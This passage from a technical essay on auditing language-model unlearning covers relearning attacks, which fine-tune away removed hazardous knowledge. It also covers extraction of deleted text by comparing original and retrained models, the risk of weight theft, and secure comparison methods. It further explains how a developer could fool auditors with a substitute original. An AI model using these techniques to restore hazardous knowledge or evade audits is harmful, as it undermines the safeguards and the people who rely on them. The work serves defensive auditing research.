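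The delay also depends on the training algorithm. Tran and Woo designed an unlearning method to lengthen the delay, and it generally did so with plain gradient descent on image classifiers. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, they had to use another algorithm, Adam, and compared the loss with that of the original model. Adding their method to SALUN on Stable Diffusion halved the share of nude images, from 0.50 to 0.25, but slightly shortened the delay, from 530 to 507.

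An attacker can choose whichever fine-tuning settings work best, so an auditor should try several. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates in their main experiments. They searched more widely when testing a model that its developers had trained to resist fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning it was as accurate as the original.

### Models that start from the same score

Differences in starting scores also distort the simplest measure of relearning, the number of points a model gains. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to newer unlearning methods. These are some of their results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, on which the original scored 57.6%:

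| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.0 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 26.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain parts of the model away from those of the original. CIR and MCU use different methods to keep unlearning from concentrating on patterns that many texts share.

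Two of these models started at 26.0% and 25.9%, so an ordinary test could not have distinguished them. After fine-tuning, they scored 52.0% and 31.6%. Measured from a floor of 25%, one recovered 83% and the other 20%. Without a floor, the more robust model would seem to have recovered 55%, because 31.6 is 55% of 57.6.

The gain can be misleading when models start from different scores. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR cut the gain by 11.3 points, but the final score fell by only 5.6. The rest of the apparent improvement came from a higher starting score. The model without MCU started at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from chance, probably because it had learned to avoid the right answers. It could rise to 25% without any knowledge of cybersecurity. An auditor should compare models with similar starting scores, or use their final scores.

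Xiao and colleagues did not measure a floor, but 25% may be about right for their questions. One model scored 26.4% on their biology questions after fine-tuning, so it had not learned a useful trick such as picking the longest answer. But unlearning might have made that model slower to learn such tricks, and only testing a model that never knew the material could rule this out.

They also looked at how relearning reverses the changes inside a model. Unlearning mainly moves activations along the directions in which they already vary most. For each direction $v_k$, they calculated how much of that movement the fine-tuning undid:

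$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_{\text{un}} - h_{\text{re}},\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_{\text{un}} - h_{\text{orig}},\, v_k\rangle},$$

where $h_{\text{orig}}$, $h_{\text{un}}$ and $h_{\text{re}}$ are the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. A value of 1 means that they have returned to where they were in the original. For the directions with the most variation, it often exceeded 0.9.

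In a simplified mathematical model of relearning, the share of unlearning's change along a direction that is reversed after $t$ steps is about $1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 t}$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variation along that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variation. MCU therefore tries to make unlearning act on the directions with less variation. Checking whether this has worked requires the original model's activations.

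### The choice of fine-tuning text

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of a text can matter more than its topic, so virology texts may not be the best way to bring back knowledge of virology. In BLUR, an earlier benchmark, texts closer to the removed topic had restored more. But BLUR's collections of text differed in size, and a model trained once through a larger collection gets more updates.

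Yoon, Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of updates for every collection. Because recovery can peak and then decline, they counted the best result at any step. Most of the advantage disappeared. For models that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as descriptions of the character. The researchers scored recovery by how closely the answers matched the original model's, so this comparison requires the original's answers but not its weights.

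The next experiment used TOFU's invented authors to separate the effect of a question's form from the effect of its topic. A model unlearned ten authors, and the test was whether it could still give their full names. One set of fine-tuning questions covered the same ten authors but asked about other things, such as where they were born. A second set asked for the full names of different authors. The second set restored far more of the forgotten names. In one case it restored names within a few updates, while the first set restored none even after many.

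This result is hard to explain as new learning, because a model can't learn the forgotten names from questions about other people. Those questions still restored more than the questions about the forgotten authors, which did contain the names. The test accepts only an exact full name, so a model that never knew these authors would almost never pass by guessing. A separate floor model therefore matters less here than on a multiple-choice test.

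Deeb and Roger's test meets this condition, because $T$ and $V$ have the same question format. An auditor who fine-tuned only on virology papers might miss knowledge that fine-tuning on quiz questions would bring back. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that the knowledge was also harder to restore when the developer reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning. An auditor should therefore try several forms of text.

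### What each claim requires from the original

Some claims about relearning do not involve the original model, while others require someone to train it:

| Claim | Needed from the original | Other comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores 58% after this fine-tuning | nothing | none |
| The answers were already in the weights | nothing | a floor, or facts that nobody could guess or infer |
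| The model relearns no faster than one that never knew | nothing | a model that never knew, with its weights |
| 78% of the original's knowledge came back | its score on the same questions | a floor |
| Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is 88% | its score after the same fine-tuning | none |
| Fine-tuning moved the activations back towards the original's | its activations | none |
| Fine-tuning moved the weights back towards the original's | its weights | none |

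The top row covers how much an attacker could get out of a model, which is the claim most relevant to publishing it. An auditor can test this claim on the unlearned model alone, and doesn't need the original to show that knowledge was still in the weights either. If a model has never seen the questions in $V$, can't infer their answers and still gets many of them right after training on $T$, then unlearning did not remove those answers.

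The auditor needs the original model for comparison when the developer claims to have removed a certain share of the knowledge, though the original's ordinary test score is usually enough for an estimate. If fine-tuning would also have improved the original, comparing against that score overstates how much knowledge came back. A developer who objects to the result can run the same fine-tuning on the original and report the new score without giving the auditor a copy of the model.

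For hazardous knowledge from pretraining, the floor, a model retrained without that knowledge, will often be harder to obtain than the ceiling. A small open model that scores at chance could stand in for it, though it might learn less from the same fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning the original produces another model with all the hazardous knowledge, and this model may answer questions about it better than the original does. Whoever ran the test must protect the new model or delete it.

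## The risk created by sharing the original model

To compare the original model with the unlearned one, an auditor needs some information about the original, which can range from a single test score to the complete weights. The more the auditor holds, the more damage a leak can do. A thief who gets the original's weights can use the model directly. Someone who can query both models can recover more of the removed text than they could from either one alone, and evidence that a deletion took place can reveal what the developer deleted.

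The simplest danger is that someone steals the original model and uses it directly. The hazardous knowledge is still in the weights, so the thief doesn't have to undo any unlearning, and can fine-tune away any refusals. The developer can't block the thief, and nobody can recall the weights once they have spread.

### What the two models reveal together

A language model can repeat some of its training text word for word, but usually only a small part. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, recovered more by also using a second model trained without the removed text. They made the original models by fine-tuning two open language models on a collection of text, then made the retrained references by repeating the fine-tuning without a tenth of that text. In most of the experiments, the attacker knew the first half of each removed sentence and tried to produce the rest.

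The original and retrained models learned the same grammar, general knowledge and retained text, so where their predictions differ, the removed text is the likely cause. Suppose a sentence could continue with either of two words. The original model gives the more ordinary word a probability of 40% and the other 30%, so on its own it would choose the ordinary word. The retrained model gives them 45% and 2%. The removed text made the second word 15 times as likely and the first slightly less likely, so the second is probably the word that appeared in that text.

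The table gives the share of removed passages that the attacker recovered exactly:

| Removed text | Model | Retrained model only | Original only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers from WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers from WMDP | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
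| TOFU's invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU's invented authors | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

On the WMDP text, using the second model nearly tripled the amount extracted from Phi-1.5 but added only 2.5 points for the larger Llama 2. The text came from WMDP's retain set, which consists of general biology papers, so it was not hazardous despite the name. Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 are both small by current standards, and they learned the text through fine-tuning, which repeats each passage several times. Text from pretraining would probably be harder to extract, since each document may appear only once.

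The attack also worked less well after approximate unlearning, the kind that developers use for hazardous knowledge. For the invented authors, extraction from the original Phi-1.5 alone recovered 7.0% of the answers. Using it together with a model unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO raised this to between 7.3% and 9.0%, compared with 12.0% for the retrained model. Wu and colleagues found that the gain shrank as the unlearned model lost general ability. A damaged model's predictions differ from the original's for many reasons, so the difference no longer clearly identifies the removed text.

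A thief who wants instructions for something dangerous has little use for this attack, because their exact wording hardly matters and asking the original model is easier. A thief with both the original and the unlearned model is a greater threat to people whose private records are in the training data and to owners of copyrighted text.

The attacker needs only the two models' probabilities, and someone could have saved the original's before the unlearning. An auditor's log of the original's probabilities therefore needs protection even if the auditor never had the weights. Once a developer publishes the unlearned model, anyone who steals the original has both models.

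Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Training the second model on unrelated text, up to ten times the amount removed, lowered the recovery only slightly. Adding random noise during training could cancel most of the advantage of having both models, but that much noise also destroyed most of what the model had learned from fine-tuning.

Access to both the original and unlearned models can also expose data that nobody asked to remove. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers before and after unlearning. A classifier's confidence tends to stay stable on retained images, which it has memorised, and to shift more on images it has never seen. Someone who queries both models can use this difference to infer which images are in the training data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes cases where deleting one person's data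 compromises the privacy of others even with perfect retraining.

### When evidence of deletion shows what was deleted

Recognising a deleted item is easier than reconstructing it. In 2025, Mou, Deepak and colleagues, in *FUMA*, made copies of Llama 2 7B unlearn a single question and its answer, then tried to pick that question out of five candidates. They compared several clues on 101 unlearned models:

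| Clue | Models needed | Access needed | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | none | none | 20% |
| Loss on the question | unlearned only | output | 20% |
| Change in loss from original to unlearned | both | output | 49% |
| Size of the gradient | unlearned only | weight | 41% |
| Gradient in the adapter compared with the rest of the model | unlearned only | weight | 99% |

Someone who could see only outputs had to guess without the original, but was right about half the time with it. Someone with the unlearned model's weights did much better even without the original, and was still right 98% of the time with 1,000 candidates. In a separate test without a prepared shortlist, Mou and colleagues found the right question among 2,878 possibilities in 90% of cases. A developer that publishes an unlearned model's weights may therefore reveal what it removed, whether or not it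 shares the original.

The 99% figure depends on the unlearning method, which trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. The best clue compares gradients inside the adapter with gradients elsewhere. Gradients outside the adapter identified the question only 33% of the time. If a developer merged the adapter into the other weights before publishing, an attacker would probably need the original model to separate them again. The unlearning also repeated one question 600 times, which is far more concentrated than unlearning a whole field.

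A developer that removes a field such as virology usually wants the public to know, so the topic is rarely secret. WeightWatch could find clues to an erased topic in the weight difference, but the sensitive information would be which particular techniques or documents were removed. To identify individual records, an attacker also needs candidates to test. Gulati and Wunder describe an insider who has both checkpoints and a pool of possible records.

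A developer who deliberately strengthens the evidence can make the problem worse. When Tiwary and colleagues widened the gap between the two models' probabilities on the forget set, outsiders could also detect the deletion more easily from the unlearned model's answers. The attacker's advantage (how far the AUC is from 0.5) rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for one unlearning method and from 0.10 to 0.30 for another.

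To hide the signal again, Tiwary and colleagues let the original model write the answers. A filter compares the two models' probabilities for each draft and rejects drafts with too much content to which the unlearned model assigns a low probability. This reduced the attacker's advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method. But the original, which still contains everything the developer promised to delete, then has to stay on the servers for as long as the service runs. They warn that someone who obtained either model's weights might exploit the gap between the two models to extract the deleted data, so they consider this approach unsafe for open-weight models without other safeguards.

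Withholding the original does not remove every privacy cost. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, consider an auditor who only queries the unlearned model and wants to catch developers that did part of the unlearning and stopped. The answers that expose such a developer also contain information about whether a particular record is in the retained data. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the audit passes incomplete unlearning, $\alpha'$ the chance that it fails complete unlearning, and $\beta$ the auditor's advantage over guessing about the record. For convex models, whose training loss has a single lowest point, they prove that with enough training data, approximately

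$$\beta \geq \min(\kappa, 1)\,(1 - \alpha - \alpha').$$

The factor $\kappa$ is large if the record affects the model in much the same way as the forget set does. When the forget set is at most a tenth of the training data, Tang and colleagues give a lower bound of $0.2\,(1-\alpha-\alpha')$ on the auditor's advantage for the most exposed record. If the audit errs 5% of the time in each direction, the advantage is at least 0.18. In a test where half the records are members, the auditor would then be right at least 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

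Most records are much less exposed than that. The factor $\kappa$ also falls with the square root of the forget set's size, so removing a large body of text leaks less about any one retained record. The proof does not cover language models, though experiments with small neural networks showed the same tension. The leak is about whose data was retained, so it matters for medical or customer records but very little for hazardous biology.

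### Routes of theft and the number of copies

The best-known study of how someone could steal a model is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research institute. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, counts 38 routes in nine categories. A thief might run unauthorised code by exploiting a software flaw that already has a patch or one that the defenders don't know about. The study also covers stolen passwords and other credentials, break-ins, compromised suppliers, and bribed or coerced staff. All of these could work against an auditor as well as a developer.

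Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Giving an auditor a copy puts the weights on more systems and gives more people access. The auditor may also have weaker defences than the developer. The RAND study defines five levels of security, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the highest as one that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. For that level, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with strictly separated systems and one-way data connections. A small auditing organisation is unlikely to have anything similar.

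RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts model weights with a developer's technical know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Weights are a single digital object, so they are easier to secure, but one successful theft takes the whole model.

Each additional copy gives thieves another chance. Suppose the developer's copy has a 2% chance of theft in a year, the auditor's has a 3% chance, and the two are independent. The chance that someone steals at least one of them is

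$$1 - (1 - 0.02)(1 - 0.03) = 1 - 0.98 \times 0.97 = 0.0494,$$

or 4.94%, more than twice the risk of the developer's copy alone. With ten auditors at 3% each, it would be $1 - 0.98 \times 0.97^{10}$, or about 28%. The yearly chances are invented for illustration, and real ones would be very hard to estimate.

Thefts may not be independent, since one flaw in widely used software could expose both copies. If every theft from the developer coincided with one from the auditor, the total risk would be 3%. If the two never happened together, it would be 5%. The total risk is therefore at least as high as the risk to the worst-protected copy. Sharing could also raise the risk to that copy, because an attacker who learns that a small auditor has the weights may target the auditor instead of the developer.

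### What a theft would add

The probability of theft matters only if the thief gains something that was not already available. Let $o$ be the original's score on a test of hazardous knowledge, $p$ the best public model's score, and $r$ the score that the unlearned model reaches after fine-tuning, if its weights are public. A rough measure of what the theft adds is

$$\max\big(0,\; o - \max(p, r)\big).$$

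If the original is weaker than public models, stealing it adds nothing on this measure. Zephyr-7B scored well below newer open models on WMDP's biology questions even before RMU, so a thief interested in biology would do better to download one of those. But a test score can miss specialised skills, so a developer that trained its model on unusual laboratory data can't rely on this comparison alone.

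In a closed deployment, the developer runs the unlearned model on its own servers and publishes no weights. The theft of either model would be a serious loss, because even the unlearned one has most of the original's other abilities. Stealing the original would also give thieves the hazardous knowledge, and the auditor's copy gives them a second place to steal it from. If the developer also serves the original to approved researchers, its weights are already on machines that answer outside requests. SecurityWeek reports that, according to the RAND study, it is doubtful whether current methods can secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

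If the developer releases the unlearned model openly, anyone can download it, so a thief would steal the original only for the knowledge the developer removed. The value of the theft then depends on how well the unlearning worked. Suppose the original scores 65% on a four-option test and other public models score about 25%, which is chance. If fine-tuning raises the unlearned model's score to 58%, anyone can already recover most of the knowledge, and the theft adds 7 points. If fine-tuning raises the score only to 33%, the theft adds 32 points.

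Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates suggest that the first case is more likely with many current methods. But sharing the original model becomes more dangerous as unlearning improves, so a developer whose method works has the most to lose from a leak.

Sharing the original model also adds less harm once public models have similar capabilities. A developer could wait until then to share it safely, but would already have released the unlearned model without letting auditors compare the two.

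This problem does not arise in many academic studies of unlearning because they start from public models. Anyone can download the original version of the RMU model, and both Wu and colleagues and Mou and colleagues built their originals from public models and benchmark data, so the researchers could keep every checkpoint without endangering anyone. For them, a test that needs the original's full weights is little more trouble than one that needs only its score. But the developer of an unreleased model might let an auditor run the second test and refuse the first.

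### Duties to delete personal data

If the removed material is personal data, the developer may have no right to keep the original model. In certain circumstances, Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organisation to erase their data without undue delay. Gulati and Wunder note that Article 17 does not define a test for whether a trained model still reflects a deleted record. It also does not mention model weights, so a regulator first has to decide whether the weights contain personal data.

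The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, is insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the model itself, if that is proportionate.

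An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests how an original model could fail that standard. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 invented patient records and removed 100 of them by retraining. An attacker with limited knowledge of a patient, such as a name and date of birth, could recover 14% of the removed records exactly from the original model, none from the retrained model, and 21% by using both models together. A regulator who assessed each model separately would underestimate the risk of keeping the two together.

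A developer that keeps such an original for an audit is still storing data that someone asked it to erase. Sending a copy to an auditor discloses the data again. Under Article 19, the developer must also tell every recipient about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, so the auditor would have to deal with the request too.

The GDPR may allow a quick comparison. A developer normally has a month to tell a person what it has done about their erasure request, and Article 17 has an exception for data needed in legal claims. Neither provision clearly allows a developer to keep a checkpoint just so an auditor can examine it later.

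US regulators have ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, required the same for models built with data the company had illegally collected from children. After such an order, auditors have no original model to compare. Unlearning would probably not have satisfied these orders, because they cover any model developed even partly with the data, which on a plain reading includes an unlearned version.

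The conflict between keeping the checkpoint for an audit and deleting it is milder for hazardous knowledge, since nobody has a legal right to make a developer erase virology. But a model trained on the public web has also learned about many people. An auditor may need the checkpoint to check whether virology was removed at the same time as someone named in the training data asks the developer to delete the checkpoint.

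### Originals that the developer keeps anyway

Developers often have their own reasons to keep the original. They may want to try a better unlearning method on it later, return to it if unlearning damaged the model, or offer it to approved users. If they would keep it anyway, the 2% risk in the example above exists even without the audit. The audit then adds at most the 2.94 points from the auditor's copy, and nothing if no copy leaves the developer. If the developer would otherwise have deleted the original, the audit accounts for the entire 4.94%.

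This is a good reply to the claim that any use of the original creates an unacceptable danger. It doesn't justify making a second copy with weaker protection, and it doesn't apply to a developer legally required to delete the original. It is weakest for an open release, where the original is most sensitive and the developer may have no further use for it.

Such a developer could delete both copies as soon as the audit ends. At the same yearly rates, two copies that exist for two weeks have a combined theft risk of about 0.2%. But nobody could then repeat the comparison if a better test appeared later.

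## Making the comparison without handing over the weights

If the original never leaves the developer's machines, an audit adds little to the risk of theft. Most comparisons allow this, because they use numbers that the original produces instead of the weights themselves:

| Comparison | Needed from the original |
|---|---|
| Test scores, and the share of knowledge that remains ($R$) | answers to the test questions, or the probabilities of the options |
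| Change in loss, and utility ratio | probabilities for chosen passages |
| RUV, CKA and PCA distance | activations on chosen inputs |
| UDS | predictions after someone inserts another model's activations |
| J-Access | activations and derivatives |
| Share of knowledge that returns in a relearning test | a ceiling score, ideally after the same fine-tuning |
| Weight difference, and FRAG | the weights |

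For everything except the bottom row, somebody has to run the original, and sometimes fine-tune it, but the auditor doesn't need a copy.

The results are also much smaller than the model. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Its probabilities for the four options on all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions take up about 20 kilobytes. Activations take more space, but one vector of 4,096 numbers from each of 32 layers for each of 1,000 passages comes to about 260 megabytes, or 2% of the model's size. A developer can therefore cap outgoing data at far less than the size of the weights.

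The developer could also calculate the weight difference itself and share only the result, but this can be as dangerous as sharing the original weights. Anyone who has the unlearned model can subtract the difference and recover the original exactly, since $W_{\text{orig}} = W_{\text{un}} - \Delta W$. Even a summary of the difference may be enough, since Zhong and Raghunathan restored most of an RMU model's biology score using only the main directions of its weight difference. A developer can report the distance between the models, the layers that changed or a FRAG score with much less risk, but the main directions need nearly as much protection as the weights.

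### The developer runs the auditor's tests

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor sends questions and code to the developer, who keeps the weights, runs both models and returns only scores, probabilities or activations. The auditor has to trust that the developer used the right checkpoints, ran them at the same precision and didn't pick the best of several attempts.

The developer also sees the questions, and could train the unlearned model to fail them. To prevent this, the auditor can withhold the questions until the developer has committed to a final version of the unlearned model. The developer can commit by giving the auditor a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes.

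The auditor can catch honest mistakes by having the developer run the same code on a public model and checking the results against the auditor's own run. This doesn't catch a dishonest developer, who could run the public model correctly and still falsify the results for the checkpoints from before and after unlearning.

### A restricted interface

The auditor can instead send questions directly to both models over a network. The developer keeps the weights, but the auditor sees the raw output and can follow up on a strange answer. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that also offer some grey-box and white-box tools without exposing the weights. An auditor could use one to compare the models' activations or even to fine-tune the original on the developer's servers. The auditor still has to trust that the model behind the interface is the right one.

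The evaluator still receives the model's answers, some of which contain hazardous knowledge. Someone with enough of these answers could use them to train another model. Charnock and colleagues add that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as the width of its layers. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, access only to what the evaluator's task requires, and a log of everything the evaluator does.

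Attackers target auditors' systems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to an account it used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

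Someone who stole a key to the original model could ask it dangerous questions until the developer cancelled the key. That would be a serious leak, but the developer could stop it, whereas stolen weights can't be recalled.

### Work on the developer's premises

An auditor who works in the developer's building, on its computers, can make every comparison in the table, including those that need the weights. Only the auditor's report has to leave the building, usually after the developer has checked it for confidential information. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including document review rooms, escorts and personnel screening. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

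The auditor still relies on machines that the developer controls, but has more ways to check their output. For example, the auditor can calculate the hash of the checkpoint file, read the unlearning code, compare dates in the training logs and ask the engineers which checkpoint they started from. To deceive the auditor, the developer would have to keep the file, code, logs and engineers' answers consistent with the false account, probably with help from several employees.

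### A secure enclave

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions. A program that both have approved runs the tests and releases only the results they agreed on, so the developer doesn't learn the questions and the auditor doesn't learn the weights.

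Before sending anything, each side can ask the chip for an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. If the program also calculates a hash of the weights, the auditor can confirm which file produced the results. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved program instead of the developer's account of the run. Someone with physical control of the machine may still be able to tamper with its hardware.

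The program has to limit what it releases, because an auditor who could run any program could run one that prints the weights. Agreeing on every calculation in advance also makes it hard to investigate an unexpected result, which is one reason to prefer on-site work for exploratory audits. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. They think enclaves and cryptographic proofs will probably have to become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can use them reliably at scale.

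### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof lets the auditor check an answer without trusting the developer or the hardware. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it, the provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from that model. The commitment is a short piece of data that fixes the weights without revealing them. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it reveals nothing except that the response came from the committed model.

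Anthropic built a prototype, FlashProve, with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these figures:

| Step | Cost |
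|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | about 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving answers on one H100 chip | about 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Overhead compared with ordinary use, per chip | about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

An overhead of 72 times would be far too much for a public chatbot, but an audit needs few answers. If the auditor wants proof of the original model's answers to all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions and allows 1,024 tokens for each, the requests would total about 1.3 million tokens. Proving them would take about 3.3 hours on one chip at the reported speed. The proofs would take up 24 gigabytes, and checking them would take about six hours.

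The auditor can also check just a sample of the answers. Suppose the developer secretly uses another model for 10% of them. If the developer hands over all the answers first and the auditor then asks for proofs of 30 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one answer from the other model is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. If every answer came from the wrong model, asking for one proof would be enough to catch it.

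These systems have improved quickly. Qu's *zkGPT* presented a method that proves an inference by GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion weights, in under 25 seconds, which was 279 and 185 times as fast as two earlier systems. FlashProve handles Maverick, which is hundreds of times larger but uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Proving an inference by a model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would take much more computation.

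FlashProve is still a prototype. Its team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The software that produces the proofs hasn't been formally checked. A fault in the verifier could lead the auditor to accept a false proof, and a fault in the prover could leak information about the developer's weights. FlashProve proves which model gave a reply, so an auditor comparing losses or activations would need a proof that covers those numbers too.

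Faster methods give weaker guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds on secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. For one pass through Llama 2 7B, one of its methods was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge proof in the paper's comparison. The method withstood many kinds of attack but doesn't offer the same guarantee as a zero-knowledge proof. An auditor might accept the weaker guarantee from a developer who would face a heavy penalty if caught cheating.

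### How a false original changes the verdict

A cryptographic proof can show that the developer used the model it committed to, but not that unlearning started from that model. The developer might deliberately substitute another model or load the wrong checkpoint by mistake. The effect on the verdict depends on how the substitute differs from the true original.

A substitute with more hazardous knowledge makes the unlearning look better. Suppose the unlearned model scores 31% on a four-option test, the true original scores 65%, and the audit accepts an $R$ of at most 10%. The true value is 6/40, or 15%, so the model should fail. If the developer briefly fine-tunes the original on hazardous biology until it scores 91%, $R$ falls to 6/66, or 9%, and the model passes. The same substitution lowers the apparent share of knowledge that returns in a relearning test and increases the change in loss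 on the forget set.

A weaker substitute raises $R$, so using one would usually hurt a dishonest developer. But if the substitute scores close to 25%, the auditor can't tell whether the test detects the knowledge, and might call the audit inconclusive instead of failing the model.

A substitute that is worse at ordinary tasks can also hide damage from unlearning. Suppose the loss on retained text is 2.08 for the true original and 2.20 for the unlearned model. The utility ratio is $e^{0.12}$, or 1.13, which exceeds Gulati and Wunder's limit of 1.10. If the substitute has a loss of 2.13, the ratio falls to $e^{0.07}$, or 1.07, and the damaged model passes. Someone trying to cheat would therefore benefit most from a substitute that performs better than the original on the hazardous subject and worse on everything else. Heavy fine-tuning on the forget set could produce both effects.

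A developer could manipulate the internal comparisons in similar ways. Adding random noise to the original's weights would increase the weight difference and could hide the directions that WeightWatch looks for. For UDS, the developer could rewrite the original's weights so that its answers stayed the same but its activations took a different form. The rewritten model could no longer use activations from the unlearned model, so knowledge that the unlearned model still had would seem to be gone. An auditor can test for this by inserting the unlearned model's activations for facts that nobody tried to remove. If those facts don't transfer either, the comparison is faulty.

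A false original doesn't affect a score measured on the unlearned model alone, before or after fine-tuning.

### Showing that the original is genuine

The easiest safeguard is a hash of the original checkpoint, which the developer gives to the auditor before unlearning starts. A common type of hash is 256 bits long, and no one knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the hash of the file used in the audit matches, the developer hasn't altered the file since handing over the hash. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, so the auditor can keep it without special protection.

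A developer who provides the hash only when the audit begins could already have prepared a substitute. An early hash prevents that, but it doesn't prevent a fraud planned from the start, in which the developer commits to a model it never intended to unlearn. The auditor also needs evidence that the answers come from the file with this hash. This could be an attestation from an enclave, a cryptographic proof, or a calculation the auditor watches on the machine in use.

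If nobody recorded a hash in time, a lineage test can check whether one model descends from the other. Unlearning generally changes each weight only slightly, so the weights before and after it should be very similar. Separately trained models should not have such similar weights, even if they behave alike, as with the imitation network in Kodama and colleagues' study.

For some unlearning methods, the developer can show that the two models are related without revealing any weights. RMU changes only three layers, so if the developer gives the auditor a separate hash for each layer of both models, 29 of the 32 layers in a 32-layer model should match. A method that changes every layer would leave no matches, and the developer would have to calculate the models' similarity on its own machines or in an enclave.

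A lineage test can rule out an unrelated model, but a falsified original made by fine-tuning the true one could pass because it would also be closely related. If the developer had fine-tuned only the three layers that RMU changes, even the hashes of the other 29 layers would match.

Repeating the unlearning run is a better way to detect that kind of substitute. The auditor, or the developer under the auditor's supervision, applies the recorded unlearning procedure to the supposed original and compares the result with the unlearned model. If someone had fine-tuned the supposed original on extra biology, the two should differ. Repeating the run takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

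The unlearning run can be reproduced exactly only if the developer kept the exact data, their order, the settings and the random numbers. For RMU, these include its random direction, because a different one would give different weights. An exact match may also require special hardware or software settings, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. If an exact match isn't possible, the auditor can repeat the run several times from the same starting model, measure how much the results vary, and check whether the unlearned model lies within that range. The auditor should also read the code, since a dishonest developer could supply a script that ignores the starting model and loads the expected result.

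Successfully repeating the unlearning run connects the original to the unlearned model, and a hash committed early shows that the developer didn't alter the original later. Together they make it hard for the developer to pass off a false original, though the auditor still has to know that the repeated run used the committed file. An auditor without access to the premises would probably need an enclave to confirm this, because proving a whole training run cryptographically is much harder than proving that a model produced a particular reply.

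A simpler check is to compare the checkpoint with older test results. If the developer published or recorded a biology score for the original model before planning the unlearning, the checkpoint should reproduce that score under the same conditions.

### The access auditors have today

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice expects the developers that have signed it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice, except that it can be "best practice", "the state of the art" or a more innovative process. They propose three levels that they believe correspond to these terms. If an evaluator had that access to the original, it would allow the following comparisons:

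| Level | Access to the model and information | Term in the Code | Possible comparisons with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
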